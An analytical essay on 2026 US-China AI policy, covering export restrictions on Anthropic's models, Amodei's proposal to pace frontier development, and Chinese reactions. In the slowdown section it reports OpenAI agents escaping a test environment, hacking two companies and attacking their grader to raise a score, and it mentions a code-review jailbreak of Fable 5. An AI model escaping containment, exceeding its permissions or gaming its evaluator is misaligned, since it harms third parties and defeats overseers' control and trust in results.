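Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered it by letter to suspend access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

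The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed officials had heard of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Such requests are hard to police because finding flaws helps both defenders and attackers.

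Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Before the launch, its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic doubted that any company could stop every narrow jailbreak, and warned that holding every company to the same standard would halt all new frontier models. It still wanted Congress to let officials block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

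The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026). By then it had alarmed the American AI industry. Customers who fear that the US government may cut off their access to AI have a reason to prefer models they can download and keep, many of which are Chinese. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics research centre, called this "a big advantage to open models" in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*.

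American companies remained under tighter restrictions than Chinese ones even after the directive ended. OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of its GPT-5.6 model. The administration considered action against Chinese open models but left them out of its unpublished testing framework after American technology companies objected. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls the result a de facto secret licensing system, under which Chinese models face far fewer restrictions in the United States than American models do.

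The directive is therefore a counterexample to the effect claim. Officials restricted AI because of a hacking risk, and the restriction hurt an American company and may have helped its Chinese competitors. The directive also fits badly with the pretext claim, since Anthropic already refused to serve China and the government gained little against Beijing by taking the models away from everyone else.

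Critics can still point out that the order sorted people by nationality. Taken literally, it would have let an American criminal use Fable 5 while barring a British engineer who worked on its safeguards. Officials may have chosen export controls, which are rules about foreigners, because they were the quickest legal power available. But if so, they used a law designed for rivalry between states to address a danger that could come from anyone.

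### China as a reason not to regulate

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the most consistent in citing China as a reason not to slow down. In June 2026 he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). At a public event on 8 September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). The same day he rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

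Bessent stated a prediction about Beijing as fact. The Center for American Progress, which wanted him to raise the subject with Chinese officials, wrote that nobody knew how they would respond. It said his remark could mean either that Chinese cooperation might change his mind or that he would refuse to slow down whatever China did.

AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that Trump accepted the need for some AI regulation on 13 September, the day after Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Trump gave no specifics and said that winning the race would itself help to address the risks. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said the same day that Congress would not lead on AI safety regulation and that losing the edge over China would be a "national security threat".

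The next day Trump published six posts calling the fear that AI would destroy the world a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and argued that a slowdown would waste the American lead. On 26 September, just after a summit with Xi in Washington, he said that people who wanted brakes on AI were trying to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also opposed working with China on the technology, arguing that a country in the lead should not open its AI to others.

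Trump's tone softened in November, but his argument about China did not change. "I don't mind guardrails," he told the CBS programme 60 Minutes, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), but he did not want regulation to leave America far behind China. He wrongly claimed that Beijing imposed no limits of its own; China requires companies to register models and report some incidents. On 19 November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi called at the same meeting for AI to remain under human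 control.

The administration accepted some cooperation. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Bessent said in November that he also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

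Trump's statements are the clearest evidence against the claim that his administration used AI safety as a pretext for containing China. He publicly called AI catastrophe nonsense and his government restricted China anyway, so the restrictions evidently do not depend on a president who believes the safety community's warnings. Days before he spoke in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American-designed chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

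### The critics' reply

A defender of the containment reading can answer that these were quarrels over means among people who agreed on the goal. Amodei began his refusal of the Pentagon's terms, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and "defeat our autocratic adversaries". He also boasted that Claude had been the first frontier model on the government's classified networks. After the designation, Anthropic stressed that military decisions belonged to the military and that its two exceptions were its only concerns. In April, Bessent praised Mythos as a step that would keep America ahead of China (Miami Herald, *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*), only weeks after his own government had blacklisted Anthropic, which made the model.

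The contested limits also mainly protect Americans, as the Fudan researchers complained. Amodei supported lawful intelligence work against foreigners. He objected to autonomous weapons largely because the models were not reliable enough, so that limit may disappear once they improve.

The blacklisting did not end Anthropic's partnership with the government. The Financial Times report cited by the Fudan researchers described Anthropic engineers helping the National Security Agency use Mythos. Anthropic did not announce that model until April, so at least some of this work probably came after Trump's order. In September the same agency helped write the advisory that backed American companies' complaints about Chinese distillation. The November rule on foreign data centres resembles what Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra had asked the Senate for a year earlier, although Business Standard links it to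 an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia, not to Anthropic's lobbying. Observers in Beijing may consider the contract dispute minor compared with how much Anthropic and the government agree on.

This reply is persuasive about the shared goal and supports the co-optation claim, but not the pretext claim, because people can want to beat China and also sincerely fear AI. It also understates the disagreement over whether safety rules should bind American companies, which is more than tactical. Anthropic wants a law that would let the government block an unsafe American model, while Trump opposes robust regulation of any kind. A critic who counts every instance of cooperation as proof of containment and dismisses every conflict as a detail has made the theory impossible to test.

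The critics would have a stronger case if they accused Washington of putting competition ahead of safety. If safety served competition, officials should cite the dangers of AI when they want to hold China back. Bessent, Johnson and Trump mostly did the reverse, citing China when they wanted to avoid slowing or regulating American companies. Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, came close to making this accusation in September. Xin told the Global Times that containing China was taking up more of Washington's attention, while safety and long-term risks were "in danger of being pushed aside". But in the same interview (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*), Xin also warned against using AI governance to lock in a technological lead.

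If American safety advocates are helping to contain China, Beijing has reason to resist their proposals. If competition is sidelining them, Beijing could help them by offering a slowdown that outsiders can verify, which would remove Bessent's stated reason for refusing one.

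## The September 2026 slowdown proposal and China's response

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked American AI companies to slow down and Washington to keep advanced chips away from China. Earlier documents are easier to classify. In his 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan sought a lead and did not mention loss of control, while Max Tegmark opposed racing China at all. Because Amodei combined the two aims, critics can treat the slowdown as cover for the chip limits, while supporters can defend the limits as a condition for slowing down.

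### The months before the essay

In June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The offer was conditional on a verified halt by rival laboratories in other countries.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a test of hacking ability. By the end of the month more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI down. They wrote that no laboratory could slow down by itself because of "intense competitive pressure". OpenAI's chief executive,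 Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording.

The petition is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI safety is a pretext for containing China. Its signers wanted to slow their own employers, and an international framework would hardly work without China. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI research scientist who signed, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks. Zhao saw rivalry between countries as part of the danger, not as a reason to hurry.

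### What Amodei asked for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

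Both reasons concern loss of control, which Amodei had barely mentioned in his January 2025 articles on China. Neither reason depends on China. The incident that alarmed him happened at an American company, and he wrote that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the other companies.
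2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that this would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

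Amodei called this pacing, meaning that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. The Fudan University critics had faulted him for not supporting a pause in 2023. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thought studying current models would be worth the extra time.

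The essay's requests about China were much more specific than its third step. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei asked Washington to withhold powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He also wanted better security at American AI companies and action against unauthorised distillation. He expected these measures, if done well, to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

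Anthropic had made most of these requests before, but the rule connecting them to the slowdown was new. Amodei wrote that American companies should slow down only by an amount "limited by the lead" they held over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slowed down more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and then either lose control of their systems or be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

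### How the slowdown depends on the lead

A calculation shows why Amodei put both requests in one essay. It assumes that dangerous AI is 24 months away at the present American pace and that Chinese laboratories are 8 months behind, the gap CAISI estimated for DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May. American companies slow down to gain time for safety work but do not want a Chinese laboratory to reach dangerous AI first. Both paces in the table are percentages of the present American pace.

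| Extra time gained | American pace | Fastest Chinese pace without overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 75% | 100% |
| 12 months | 67% | 89% |
| 24 months | 50% | 67% |

In the second row, for example, American companies take 36 months to make 24 months' worth of progress. Chinese companies have 32 months' worth of progress to make in the same time, so they can move at no more than 32/36, or 89%, of the current American pace.

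Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two". With a lead of 8 months, that is possible only if China slows down as well. The two requests are therefore consistent, and someone who cares only about safety could make both.

But the calculation does not depend on why China slows down, so a chip shortage and a verified agreement would give the same result. In practice they differ, because an agreement could require Chinese companies to spend the time on safety, whereas a laboratory short of chips has less computing power for everything, including safety tests.

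The table also assumes that the United States is willing to give up its whole lead, which Amodei did not want. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The United States would keep its full 8-month lead only if China slowed down as much as it did, and the lead would grow only if China slowed down more. Preventing accidents does not require the United States to keep its lead. Amodei stated openly that he wanted to keep it because of the military danger of a Chinese lead.

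Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, argues that Amodei asserted this danger without demonstrating it. A better model is not enough to produce drones, which also need factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. That charge is unfair, since Amodei considered both possibilities. The point about drones is stronger, and resembles Jeffrey Ding's argument that armies take a long time to absorb new technology.

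Amodei also contrasted Chinese projects with American companies that were "carefully preventing" alignment risks. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, called this plainly untrue, noting that OpenAI had just admitted to six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models. Amodei's claim is also hard to reconcile with his own account of the summer's incidents. If American companies were reliably preventing these risks, they would have less need to slow down.

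Some Western critics made the opposite accusation to Beijing's, as in the headline of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Both accusations could be partly right, because the plan would give up some of the American lead for safety and try to rebuild it with chip controls.

### The November sequel

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that Congress should pass in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

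These proposals would bind American companies, including Anthropic, far more tightly than anything in Anthropic's 2025 documents on China. Someone using safety purely as a pretext against foreigners would have no reason to ask for a legal limit on the pace of AI development at home. Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's competitors, had endorsed the September essay, which weakens the objection that a market leader may like a law that stops its competitors from catching up.

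The sequel is less accommodating towards China. The third step in the September list was coordination and verification, which Amodei now summarised as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He praised the White House for agreeing with Beijing on a channel for reporting AI incidents. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. In June his company had argued that the world should at least have the option of a pause.

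Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the controls were not up for negotiation. The essays' results on the tests of motive are therefore mixed. Amodei accepted rules for American companies and, unlike many supporters of a US lead, explained how he would use part of that lead to work on safety. But he did not offer to relax the chip controls in return for safety measures that outsiders could verify.

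### Replies from Beijing

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance," according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He added that all parties should work together on AI.

The commerce ministry treated the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI. As Stan observed, the ministry was responding to a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Trump called fears about AI a hoax the same day. The essay showed what Anthropic wanted, but the government had already rejected the half of it that would have slowed American companies.

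The state-run Global Times had attacked the essay the day before, calling it a "Cold War playbook" for AI. It alleged that Amodei's true agenda was to curb China's development and "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The first charge is largely right, since Amodei wrote that he wanted to slow China's progress, but the second is wrong, since he also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

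In the Chinese text of the commentary, the newspaper described his plan, fairly, as cutting off China's supplies to open up a gap, then seeking conditional talks on slowing down together. It also listed loss of control among the problems facing all of humanity. In June its Chinese edition had carried Chen's article, which called the fear that AI threatens human survival absurd. Chinese state media had therefore moved closer to Anthropic's view of the danger, although they rejected its proposed remedy.

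Three Chinese commentators developed the charge in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Technology policy writer Xiang Ligang found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while restricting its access to chips and computing power. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whose earlier articles had stressed worries shared by experts in both countries, now pointed to Anthropic's competition with cheap Chinese open models.

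Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, offered a more general explanation. Liu said that once people believe AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which makes it more important to policymakers, raises barriers for its competitors and increases its valuation. Anthropic might profit from warnings about AI in this way, but a company could do so whether the danger it described was invented or real. OpenAI's agents did break into other companies, so at least some of the danger is real.

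### Distrust among Chinese researchers

The reaction of Chinese engineers is better evidence of lost trust than statements by government spokesmen, who criticise American technology policy as part of their job. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post about working on AI that would soon match his skills. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes how the post went viral.

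Liu wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI with everyone. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Two Chinese business sites and the state-owned outlet Yicai covered the post sympathetically, and most comments on Chinese technology forums supported it. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Online comments are a poor guide to what most researchers believe, and DeepSeek did not endorse the post. But Zhang thinks the Chinese people in closest contact with American AI researchers are starting to see hostility to China as the only motive for American policy.

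Liu would rather AI developed more slowly, but he expects other companies to continue if he stops, and he fears what the leading company would do with its power. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race," he wrote. Amodei reasons in much the same way about China. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a follower who fears the leader's victory takes greater risks to get ahead, and Liu's post suggests that some Chinese engineers have this fear.

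According to Zhang, Chinese observers also misread Americans. Political analysts in Beijing study company accounts and opinion polls to explain what American executives do. They look for evidence of a coordinated plot and often miss Americans' sincere convictions and disagreements with one another. At a conference in Seoul that summer, Zhang told a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years about Amodei's view that if democracy is better than autocracy and AI will bring enormous power, democracies should have it first. The man found this almost too simple to believe.

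The conversation shows how the pretext claim can seem obvious in China and still be false. To people who find Amodei's stated beliefs implausible, a hidden motive looks like the better explanation. More statements of sincerity from Anthropic would therefore probably persuade few people in China.

### What cooperation could look like without chips

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the main practical objection to Amodei's plan. If the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, Lee told ABC News, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

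The two governments can cooperate in ways that do not require chips, such as warning each other about accidents, comparing testing methods and agreeing on limits for military AI. In an interview with CBS News after the essay, Amodei said they could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. The United States set a precedent when it shared nuclear locks with the Soviet Union while it and its allies were withholding other advanced technology from the Soviet bloc.

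A verified slowdown would be much harder. Inspectors would probably have to know how many advanced chips each company has and what it uses them for. A Chinese company that trains models on smuggled chips could not declare those chips without admitting to the smuggling. The export controls therefore give such companies a reason to hide chips that inspectors would need to count.

An equal slowdown also has a drawback for Beijing. If both countries cut their pace by half, China stays as far behind in capability as it is now and needs twice as long to reach the present American level. Chen made the same complaint about carbon quotas, and the chip controls strengthen it by withholding hardware that might let China catch up.

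Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accept that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They draw a different conclusion from Lee's question, arguing that Washington should be prepared to use the threat of "throttling" trade to encourage a deal that binds both sides. On this view, trade restrictions can give China a reason to cooperate and need not be an obstacle.

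This differs from containment because a threat works as leverage only if the other side can avoid it by agreeing. If Washington intends to restrict chips whatever China does, Beijing gains nothing by slowing down. Amodei's promise to maintain export controls is hard to combine with this strategy, unless Washington threatens additional restrictions or offers something else.

The strategy has other difficulties. China can restrict trade too. In 2025 it responded to tariffs by limiting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. American chips may also be losing value as a bargaining tool. After the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington lets them buy, because China was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*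 (2026). Bessent thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, so access to Nvidia's best chips could still be a valuable offer.

Most importantly, a deal binding both sides needs an American government willing to slow its own companies, and Trump and Bessent had refused. Goldstein and Salib's proposal matters mainly because it shows that a person can support economic pressure on China for safety reasons without wanting that pressure to be permanent.

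### China's own mixture of safety and security

Beijing also links AI safety to national security and to its own political aims. In September the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, called for faster work on "a system for preventing and managing AI security risks". An intelligence ministry's interest is not enough to prove that Chinese talk of safety is a tool of the state, though American critics of China could claim that it is if they reasoned as Chinese critics of America do. A country's spies have good reason to worry about AI-assisted hacking, as do the American agencies that work with CAISI.

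Chinese law is stricter than American law in some respects, such as compulsory model registration and incident reporting. China does better than the United States on the test of whether a government applies safety rules to its own companies.

But Chinese safety rules also cover what models may say about politics, and *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security, makes it easy to discuss censorship and accidents together. In CAISI's tests, Chinese models repeated Communist Party positions, most often when answering in Chinese. In his post, the DeepSeek researcher Liu mentioned that AI might bring about communism and raise living standards, then broke off, explaining that he was worried about the censors. Shultz, though very critical of Amodei, cites reporting that Chinese police use AI for "predictive policing" and that the Party uses it to restrict free expression further.

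The critics' second premise is that a government sincere about safety would keep it separate from national advantage. By that standard, neither Beijing nor Washington is sincere. But if Chinese officials can worry about loss of control while also protecting the Communist Party, American officials can worry about it while also trying to stay ahead of China.

China also stands to gain from portraying American safety proposals as a bid for monopoly. It is behind at the frontier, so a limit on the most advanced AI could keep it behind, and its companies compete by giving away cheaper models that safety rules might restrict. The critique also supports Xi's call for a framework of AI governance among developing countries and his claim that China is a pioneer of open-source AI.

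Xi has repeatedly called for keeping AI under human control, but these calls require little of China because he has not publicly paired them with a limit on how fast Chinese companies can develop AI. A Chinese offer to slow down under inspection would be better evidence of what Beijing wants.

### The talks of September and November

Despite the angry exchanges, the two governments were already preparing to talk. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, eight days after the essay, to discuss trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks candid, in-depth and constructive. They were part of broader economic consultations and, unlike the 2024 Geneva talks, were led by economic negotiators on both sides.

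Expectations for the summit that followed were modest. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said a formal agreement might be near impossible, and that Trump and Xi needed only to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, saw "a growing need" for cooperation. ABC News reported both remarks in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

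At the end of the summit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House referred to "super intelligence" and Beijing to AI. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

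If agents like OpenAI's broke into a Chinese company, officials in Beijing might take it for an American attack, and a quick explanation through an incident channel could prevent retaliation. But someone has to answer the message and know what to do with it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that in mid-November public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) noted that the leaders had finished their summit without a formal AI agreement.

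Two weeks after accusing Amodei of fearmongering, Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Chinese officials evidently distinguished Anthropic's proposal from talks between governments on equal terms.

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. Afterwards he reported one result on AI: humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. He said this had nothing to do with competition, but also that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

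The Chinese account is vaguer and does not mention military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Perhaps Chinese officials thought "human control" covered military decisions, or perhaps Bessent described a general remark as an agreement. Neither account mentions a way to check compliance or a meeting of technical experts.

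### Do the controls prevent cooperation?

Amodei's essay alone is weak evidence for the effect claim, because he does not make American policy and Washington did not adopt his plan. But the events of that autumn are evidence about trust.

The talks continued while the main chip controls stayed in force, so the restrictions did not make talks impossible. American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation less than two weeks before the New York talks. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres, and three days later Xi welcomed Trump in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that Xi met Trump at the airport, the first time he had done so for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

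However, the two governments agreed only on things that required very little of them. Neither promised to slow down, admit inspectors or limit the size of a training run. The controls may have made such promises harder to obtain by raising suspicion among Chinese researchers and giving companies a reason to hide their chips. Or they may have made no difference, because Trump opposed a slowdown for his own reasons and the US made Beijing no offer.

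The damage to trust is easier to see among engineers and commentators than in what the two governments did. It is still unknown whether the controls would prevent a more demanding agreement, and finding out would require Washington to propose one that also slowed American companies.
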